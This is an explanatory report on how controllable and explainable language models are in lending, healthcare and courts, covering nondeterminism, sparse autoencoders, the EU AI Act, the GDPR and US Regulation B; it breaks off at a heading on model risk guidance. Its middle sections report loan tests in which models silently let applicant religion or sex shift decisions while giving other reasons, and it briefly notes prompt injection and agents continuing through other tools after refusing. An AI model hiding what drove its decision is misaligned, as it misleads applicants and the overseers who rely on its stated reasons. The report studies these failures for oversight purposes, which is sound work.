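# Controllability and explainability requirements for language models in finance, healthcare and law

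## What control and explanation mean for a language model

Large language models are programs that generate text. Banks, hospitals, insurers, law firms and courts use them to draft letters, summarise records, search files and help decide applications. Organisations in these fields have legal and professional duties to keep their tools within limits and to give reasons for their decisions. For language models, these duties correspond to controllability and explainability. Controllability is how reliably an organisation can keep a model's behaviour within stated limits, change it on purpose, and stop it. Explainability is how well someone can explain a model's output to a given person for a given purpose.

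Interpretability here means the study of a model's internal computation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, makes a similar distinction between explainability, which concerns why a model gave an output, and interpretability, which concerns how it got there. The paper also notes that the US standards body NIST uses the two words the other way round, so anyone reading a rule has to check which sense applies.

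### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token on the list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called decoding picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process, about a thousand times for a two-page letter.

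Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-service system has received the words "refund order please" and can do four things next: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The probability of option i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is its score, the sum runs over all the options, and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 the four probabilities come to 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. If the program draws at random from them, about one run in fifty denies the refund. Lowering T to 0.5 cuts that chance to 0.1%, and raising it to 2 lifts it to 7.9%, with the scores unchanged throughout. At a temperature of zero, programs normally take the highest-scoring token every time.

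Even at temperature zero, a model is not guaranteed to give the same answer twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the company substituted routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers matched, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds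 instead of 26.

According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), rounding changes which token a model chooses when the two top scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding shifts token probabilities noticeably when they are between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when they are near 0 or 1. If the token is "approve" or "refuse", rounding is most likely to change the decision on borderline applications.

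How much a model's output varies between identical runs depends on the firm's set-up. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models on financial tasks at IBM, 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in 12.5% of runs. They conclude that small models suit regulated work better. Results from five models aren't enough to establish this, since Thinking Machines changed the serving software and got identical output every time from a model nearly twice as large as the 120-billion-parameter one.

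A model's output can vary for reasons unrelated to its arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, live databases and new model versions among the causes. To rerun a decision from last March, a bank needs the same model and the exact text it received.

### What training fixes and what instructions change

The scores come from weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set them in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes a huge amount of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards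 desirable outputs and penalises others. Finally, they add software around the model, such as filters and links to other programs.

A firm may also give standing instructions when the model is used, such as "do not give investment advice". The program places these before the customer's question, as additional tokens. They shift the probabilities of what follows without changing the model's weights, so a forbidden sentence becomes less likely but remains possible.

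Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to build their own language models. A bank that uses a vendor's model controls the instructions it gives the model, the surrounding software, and perhaps some further training. The vendor controls the rest, including when a new version replaces the old one.

### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

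The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between the input tokens and the output scores. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the final list has only two entries, 1.0 and 0.5. The option "look up the order" has its own pair of learned numbers, 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. This calculation describes the last step completely, but a loan officer can't learn anything from it because nobody knows what the activation of 1.0 stands for.

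Real activations are also hard to read because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more patterns than it has neurons by overlapping them in the same numbers. Researchers call these patterns features and hope to find ones that a person can name, such as "this text is a refusal".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to pull the overlapping features apart. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Write x for the list of activations. The encoder turns it into a much longer list f, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from f:

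f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets low values to zero. Training makes two quantities small at once:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f(i)|

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term penalises activity in f, so that most entries stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the activations. He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, aiming for only 80 or 160 active at a time. (They penalise the number of active features, a variant of the formula above.)

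To find the features behind refusals, researchers in one study paired a request for help with hacking with a polite refusal, and recorded which features were active most often and most strongly on the refusal's tokens. They then changed those features while the model ran, which pushed it towards refusing. Changing a model's activations in this way is called steering. The result gives some evidence that the features help produce refusals rather than merely accompany them, though the activations rebuilt from features never match the originals exactly.

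### Four things to ask of control

It helps to ask separately whether a language model stays within limits, whether it behaves consistently, whether people can deliberately change it without side effects, and whether they can stop it, because the general question of whether it is under control is too vague for a risk manager to test.

A limit might be that a bank's chatbot never quotes an interest rate missing from the bank's price list. Control depends on how often the model breaks this limit, including when someone is trying to make it do so. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires effective controllability, calls for control that software can enforce during use and that survives long conversations and prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text the model reads). A written instruction is weak by that standard, and a program that checks each quoted rate against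 the price list and blocks any mismatch is stronger because it does not depend on the model's probabilities.

Measuring a language model's consistency requires defining what counts as a change in its output. A single changed character counts as a failure in Khatchadourian and Franco's headline figures, which is stricter than most lending decisions need. Khatchadourian and Franco also measure what they call factual drift, where a citation changes or a number moves by more than 5%. A bank will care most whether the decision changes when the same application is run again, or when only an irrelevant detail is different. Even a perfectly consistent model may not be accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time.

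Deliberate changes to a model often have side effects. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a controller to amplify one SAE feature at each token in a small Google model. Amplifying the features it had learned to use for a general-knowledge exam worsened the model's performance on school mathematics, but amplifying those learned for mathematics didn't affect the exam results. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the intended change, so a firm has to retest even the tasks it didn't mean to affect. The firm also has to decide what counts as a change, because banking rules prescribe steps for changing a model but, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, don't make clear what a change is for AI. A reworded instruction or a vendor's unannounced update could alter decisions as much as retraining does.

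Stopping is the easiest of the four for a chatbot, but it is harder for an agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, those under its strictest duties short of prohibition, to let a person bring them "to a halt in a safe state". What counts as a safe state may be unclear if, for example, an agent has released only one of two linked payments. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) asks whether an agent should abort at once or finish the current step, and how it should undo completed work. *Position* adds that an agent that refuses in words has not stopped if it can continue through another tool or hand the task to another agent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks be ready to withdraw a flawed model rapidly. The firm also needs a way to work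 without the model, because customers' applications will keep arriving.

### One refusal, five explanations

Suppose a bank's language model reads a loan application and recommends refusal. Several people may ask why, each for a different purpose. The loan officer, like a clinician using a model's output on a patient, must decide whether to rely on the recommendation in this case.

| Who asks | What the person has to do | What would help in this case |
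|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Contest the refusal, or apply again with a better chance | The specific reasons in plain words, and perhaps that an income of £45,000 would have been enough |
| The loan officer (in a hospital, the clinician) | Accept or override the recommendation | The entries in the file that drove it, so that the officer can spot, say, a missing second salary |
| The model validator, who assesses whether the model works as intended | Approve the model, restrict it or send it back | How income and debt affect results over thousands of applications, and where errors cluster |
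| The examiner from the bank's supervisor | Judge whether the bank understands and manages the model | Why the bank chose this model, what the validator found, and what the bank did about it |
| The judge | Decide whether this refusal was lawful | A record of the decision, and evidence on whether a factor such as religion altered it |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour in general. Applicants mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Neither kind can replace the other, because a chart of what matters across all applicants does not explain one applicant's result, and a thousand letters explaining individual decisions would not show a validator where the model fails.

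Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a more detailed explanation is not always better. The £45,000 sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the result. It is short and gives the applicant something to act on. But a smaller loan might also have reversed the result, and the sentence does not explain why the threshold is where it is. Lenders in the United States must give specific reasons for refusing credit, so a counterfactual may not be enough there.

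### Faithful and plausible explanations

All five people rely on the explanation being true of the model. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful explanation of how it arose. A persuasive explanation that leaves out the real cause is more dangerous for a reviewer. The same paper cites studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

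Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found this in loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They made pairs of synthetic applications that differed in one detail, had seven models approve or reject them, and checked whether the models cited that detail as a reason in their visible reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. In one pair, given to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one application, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed their ratio of debt to income, and rejected the other, reasoning that the same ratio was an insurmountable problem. It did not cite religion in either decision.

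Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses gave religion as a reason. The other six models cited religion too often to count as silent about it, but five of the seven favoured women without saying so. These shifts are modest, and the percentages may not hold for a current model in a real bank, because the tests used 2025 models and artificial applications, and a sentence added to an application can signal more than one thing. The loan pair still shows that reading a model's reasons is not enough, since each explanation would seem acceptable on its own and the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

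*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. However, an explanation can carry real information about a decision and still omit a factor that sometimes changes it. Partial information is useful to a validator, but an applicant's discrimination claim may depend entirely on the omitted factor.

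Nobody can check directly whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody can observe the model's decision process in a form comparable with the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as changing an input or predicting the model's behaviour, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary between tasks and models. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful therefore has to say which test supports the claim.

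### Why a credit scorecard is different

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each fact about an applicant and compare the total with a pass mark. One might give our applicant 30 points for income, 20 for three years at the same address, and 5 out of a possible 40 for a record of missed payments. The total is 55, which is below the pass mark of 70. The missed payments lost the applicant 35 points, so a clean record would have brought approval. Anyone with the scorecard can work this out, and the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself.

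Control is simpler too, because the same facts always give the same total, however the application is worded. If the bank raises the points for income, it can recalculate every past application and list exactly which results would change.

A scorecard can still be unfair or badly designed. Points for an address may act as a proxy for race, an income may be out of date, and the bank must still choose whether to measure lost points against the maximum or against the average applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that even models simple enough to read can be hard to understand. But everyone debating these problems can see the scorecard's rule. Some of that clarity is lost if a language model reads the bank statements and supplies the income figure. The points are still exact, but explaining why the applicant's income was entered as £30,000 now requires explaining the language model's output.

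## Rules on explanation and oversight that cross sectors

Whether a bank must explain how a language model arrived at an applicant's income depends on where the bank operates and what it does with the figure. In the European Union, two laws apply across sectors. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people from their personal data. The United States has no federal equivalent of either, so state laws, chiefly Colorado's, matter more there.

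### Which uses are high-risk

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product.

The list covers less than its headings suggest. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of what it does and does not cover in credit, insurance and healthcare.

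| Field | High-risk | Outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Detecting fraud, helping a customer fill in the application, handling complaints afterwards |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for people in life and health insurance | Deciding claims, designing products |
| Medicine | Judging for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare, ranking emergency calls, triaging emergency patients | Transcribing emergency calls |
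| Courts | Helping a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution | A law firm's own research tool |

The law firm's tool is not covered because the entry on courts is limited to systems for judicial authorities or people acting on their behalf, and systems for dispute resolution. The law firm William Fry notes that fraud detection is exempt in credit but not in insurance.

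Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt if it only looks up facts such as the applicant's age. It is high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, even though the official makes the final decision. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt as long as the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition conflicts with the reason people use summaries, which is to avoid reading the reports.

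Lenders will find the exemption hard to use. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation. A model that recommends refusing a loan makes such an evaluation, but it is less clear whether a model that only copies an income figure from a bank statement does.

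The Commission's guidance on these categories does not bind courts. The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, promised a final version by the end of the year.

### What providers and deployers must do

*Article 13* requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" here means making sense of an output, not studying the model's internal computation. The provider must supply instructions that state, among other things, how accurate the system is, which circumstances could make it risky, and which changes the provider has planned in advance. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to supply information that helps explain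 its output, but the wording does not clearly require anyone to build that ability.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant in particular for the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, are met.

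Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that users be able to interpret a system's output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A bank's supplier therefore does not break the rule merely because nobody can trace a language model's calculation. But a loan officer who cannot tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one is not interpreting it correctly, and the ability to override it is then of little use.

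*Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank or court must follow the provider's instructions and appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell people when it uses a listed system to make or assist decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind them.

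Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. This minimum is short for a language model, because a bank that deletes its logs after six months loses the text it would need to rerun a decision and may have nothing to examine if an applicant complains later.

A bank can also become a provider under Article 25, for example by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose such as assessing loan applications. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must then give the bank technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate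 paragraph still requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access, so a bank should settle those terms before it builds anything.

### When the duties begin

None of the duties in Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses. It also delayed them by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cooley sets out. Some other parts of the Act kept their dates, including the duty to disclose that a customer is talking to a chatbot, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

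Many systems will remain exempt for longer. A provider that has put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A firm that replaces the language model inside an older system will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.

Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Cooley lists this as an extended deadline for public authorities in general, but the regulation sets the date in its paragraph on systems already in use. A court that starts using a newly launched system in 2028 therefore could not wait until 2030.

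### Whether the right to an explanation has moved too

Article 86 gives people the right to obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer takes the decision on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

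The right does not cover every decision that people would call high-risk. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI diagnostic device cannot invoke the right if the device is classified as high-risk only because it is a regulated product. If the Commission's reading of the list is correct, someone whose health insurer refuses a claim cannot invoke it either.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. The delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte also concludes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Omnibus delays only particular obligations and leaves the general date unchanged.

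Even so, the right probably has little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies listed systems as high-risk, does not apply until then. Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts the deployer of every such system in use today.

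An applicant's lawyer could reply that anyone can identify the systems "listed in Annex III" without Article 6, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. This is a fair reply to the point about classification, but it does not address Article 111(2). An applicant may also not know that there is anything to ask about, because the duty to tell people about the system is in Article 26, which has been delayed. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

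### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

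The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) narrowed an apparent loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm could seemingly avoid it by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that an applicant would repay, and a bank had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the bank would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

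The same reasoning should apply to a vendor whose language model rates applicants for several banks. It also makes a nominal human check risky. A bank will struggle to argue that its loan officers decide if they accept 98 of every 100 refusals that a model recommends. It has a much better argument if they read each file and depart from the recommendation in a third of cases. The court set no percentage, so a bank cannot know in advance exactly how much reliance on the model is too much.

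Where a human makes the final decision, Article 86 of the AI Act can fill the gap left by the GDPR, because it requires only that the deployer decide "on the basis of" the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. A fully automated refusal would therefore normally fall under the GDPR, while a refusal by an officer who weighed the model's advice would normally fall under Article 86.

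### Explaining a model with no readable formula

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, declined to explain it fully, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles" that had produced her actual result, as quoted in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by the consumer organisation BEUC.

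Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the court, had earlier taken a similar view. According to the research group AlgoSoc, he read Article 15(1)(h) as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

The judgment helps firms that use language models in one respect. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. A bank therefore doesn't fail simply because its model has no readable formula. The court added that it may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can compute this counterfactual explanation by running the model again.

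Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed one payment. Because identical runs can differ, the bank runs the original file 20 times with the same instructions and model version, and the model refuses every time. When the bank raises the income to €45,000, the model approves in 19 of 20 runs. When the bank removes the missed payment instead, the model still refuses in all 20. The bank now has evidence to tell the applicant that income mattered and that removing the missed payment alone would not have changed the decision. If the model had refused the original file in only 12 of the 20 runs, the bank would also have to disclose that to explain the decision honestly.

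This method can detect only the influence of details the bank chooses to vary. A bank that varies only income would miss an influence such as religion, which Arcuschin and colleagues found in their loan tests.

Repeating the model's stated reasons as the explanation is even riskier, because the court required an explanation of the principles behind the actual result, and the stated reasons may not have influenced that result.

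### How the court weighs trade secrets

Austrian law generally barred access to information where disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The court rejected this blanket rule. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

For language models, trade secrecy may conflict with the duty to explain less often than vendors fear. A bank can change details in an application and report how the result changes without having the model's weights, let alone disclosing them. The bank's own instructions to the model are more sensitive. A cut-off such as "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income" may be both a trade secret and the best explanation available, and an authority would have to see it to weigh secrecy against the need for an explanation.

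### A pending change to the GDPR

The AI Omnibus did not amend the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend several data laws. It would let a firm rely on the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR even where a human could have made the decision. This would make fully automated lending easier to justify, though it would not remove the right to contest the result. In May 2026, Pinsent Masons still described the package as a plan in *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* (2026). Parliament and the Council can change the wording before adopting it, so a firm should not build a lending process around the proposed text.

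### Colorado and other US states

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to start on 30 June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. This is much broader than the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and having a human sign off on a decision would not exempt it.

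The duties mostly concern individual decisions. The law firm Constangy lists notice, record-keeping and human review, and the news aggregator Particle adds a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and a three-year period for records. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Skadden, 2026) explains that an "adverse outcome" includes a materially worse price or other term as well as reduced access. A borrower who gets a loan at a much higher rate may therefore have rights too.

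The law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but that date is uncertain. The attorney general must first adopt rules on disclosure, and Skadden treats the start date as conditional on them. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that xAI would request an injunction only once the rules were final, and that the state could not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request. A federal task force also has the job of challenging state AI laws. LawFuel advised assuming that the January date would hold, which is sensible because a firm that waits for the court may have to start keeping records at short notice.

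California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which the state approved in September 2025, give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a decision can fall outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets a consumer ask why profiling led to a decision and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different one, which is close to asking for a counterfactual explanation. Both states exempt much of what banks do with customer data, and US lenders have separate federal duties to give reasons for refusing credit.

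### The case against a right to explanation

Some critics think these rights do too little. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that rights of this kind rely on individuals who seldom have the time or expertise to use them. The same criticism applies to Article 86, because people receive an explanation only if they ask, and they can ask only after the decision. BEUC campaigned for the article but warns that it could become "a purely formal obligation". For example, a bank might answer every request with two bland sentences about income and debt.

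Others doubt that firms can comply at all. Nobody can directly check whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, so a bank could follow the rules in good faith and still give the wrong reasons.

The best answer to the doubts about compliance starts from the purpose of an explanation. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar quoted by BEUC, observes that other legal rights often determine what a person needs to know. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the data, and someone with a right to contest a refusal needs to know which factors led to it, but neither needs an account of the model's billions of weights. Running the model repeatedly with altered data can often provide enough information. If the model is too erratic even for that, Article 22 already bars fully automated decisions by default, and the bank can use a scorecard instead.

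Counterfactual explanations work less well for discrimination, because one applicant's counterfactual cannot show that a model treats a whole group differently, and few applicants could compare outcomes across groups themselves. BEUC wants deployers to provide explanations without being asked, to give reasons when they refuse one, and to expect a complaint to the supervisory authority if the explanation suggests a breach. The authority could then investigate whether the case is part of a wider pattern. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, equality bodies can also obtain a system's documentation through that authority, but the Act does not require most of that documentation until December 2027.

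## What finance requires

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and using a language model does not exempt them. The duty comes from a statute and a regulation, which courts can enforce. Bank supervisors also publish guidance on testing and controlling models. It describes what they regard as good practice, and a bank does not break the law merely by departing from it. In finance, most of the binding law on models concerns explanation, and most of what supervisors have written about control is guidance.

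### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, governs adverse action notices, the statements of specific reasons that lenders owe to people they turn down or treat less favourably. Adverse action can also mean closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

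The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or report that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary has more legal weight than ordinary guidance because the Act protects lenders from liability if they follow it in good faith.

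A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. It must disclose a factor that lowered the score, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see why it matters. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

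Regulation B requires less explanation than the EU Court of Justice did in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer in that case was entitled to know the procedure and principles behind her result, while a US applicant gets a short list of factors. But the US duty covers every refusal, including those a loan officer makes without software, so an applicant never has to prove that software made the decision.

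For scorecards, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose the averages for the earlier applicant's scorecard, which has a pass mark of 70, are as follows.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
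|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 29 | 38 |
| Address | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Payment record | 5 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 72 | 84 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short only on payment record, by 23 points. Compared with everyone, the applicant is also 8 points short on income. The lender could therefore give either one reason or two in its notice. Regulation B allows more than one correct explanation for a refusal, even when the calculation is fully visible, but the lender must draw the reasons from the calculation it actually used.

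The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to tell applicants when they relied on a credit report, and to list key factors behind any credit score they used. The CFPB warns that neither disclosure replaces the specific reasons for the lender's own decision.

### Fitting a language model into Regulation B

Regulation B distinguishes scoring systems that meet set statistical standards from all other methods, which it calls judgmental. A bank that simply asks a language model whether to approve an application has not derived its method from the records of past applicants, so the method probably counts as judgmental. For judgmental decisions, the commentary calls for the factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. That wording fits badly when a model makes the decision, but the mismatch would help a lender little, because the general requirement to describe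 the factors actually considered applies to both kinds of system.

Banks may well use a language model for only part of the process, in which case the commentary's treatment of combined systems determines what they have to explain. If the bank refuses an application because of its scorecard result, before using the language model, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the applicant passes the scorecard but the bank refuses after a language model has assessed the file, the same logic requires reasons from that assessment, even if the scorecard also counted the same factors.

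Some lenders let a scorecard decide the clear cases and send only borderline scores for a second assessment. If they refuse an application after that assessment, they need to give reasons from both stages. Rounding and irrelevant details are most likely to change a language model's answer on borderline applications. A bank that uses a model only for the second assessment would therefore have to explain it in the cases where its reasons are least stable, even though this limited use may look cautious.

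A model that only reads documents can also cause errors that the notice doesn't reveal. Suppose it overlooks a second salary on a bank statement and gives the scorecard an income of $30,000 instead of $45,000. The bank refuses the loan and lists "income" as the reason. The notice is accurate under the regulation because the scorecard did score that figure, but it need not state the figure, so the applicant may never learn of the mistake. Congress wanted notices to help people correct wrong information, and a bank could help them do so at little cost by printing the income it used.

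When a language model recommends the decision itself, the lender's main difficulty is giving accurate reasons for it. The lender must know which factors counted most, and it can't reliably find out by asking the model. It need not explain how a factor counted, so it doesn't have to trace the model's activations. If the model's explanation omits an influence such as religion, as in the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, the lender has a discrimination problem as well as an inaccurate notice.

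### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. In an endnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders would have to validate those approximations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

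The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covers the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Under the commentary on those forms, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest listed reason if that reason is not the factor it actually used. This matters for language models because a program could easily convert a model's free-form reasoning into the closest reason on the checklist.

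The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal repealed no legal requirements. Circulars of this kind never imposed any on lenders, as the agency stated in another circular published in the same issue of the Federal Register. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in effect, and refused applicants can still sue under the Act.

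Withdrawing the 2022 circular affected its main conclusion less than its endnote on validating post hoc explanations. The main conclusion follows from the regulation, which has no exception for lenders whose technology is hard to understand. The regulation is less explicit about the duty to validate. A lender might argue that its explanation method is one of the "various methods" that the commentary accepts for scoring systems. To succeed, it would still have to show that the method identifies the factors its model used, so lenders still need validation in practice even though the CFPB no longer spells this out.

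### The model risk guidance of April 2026

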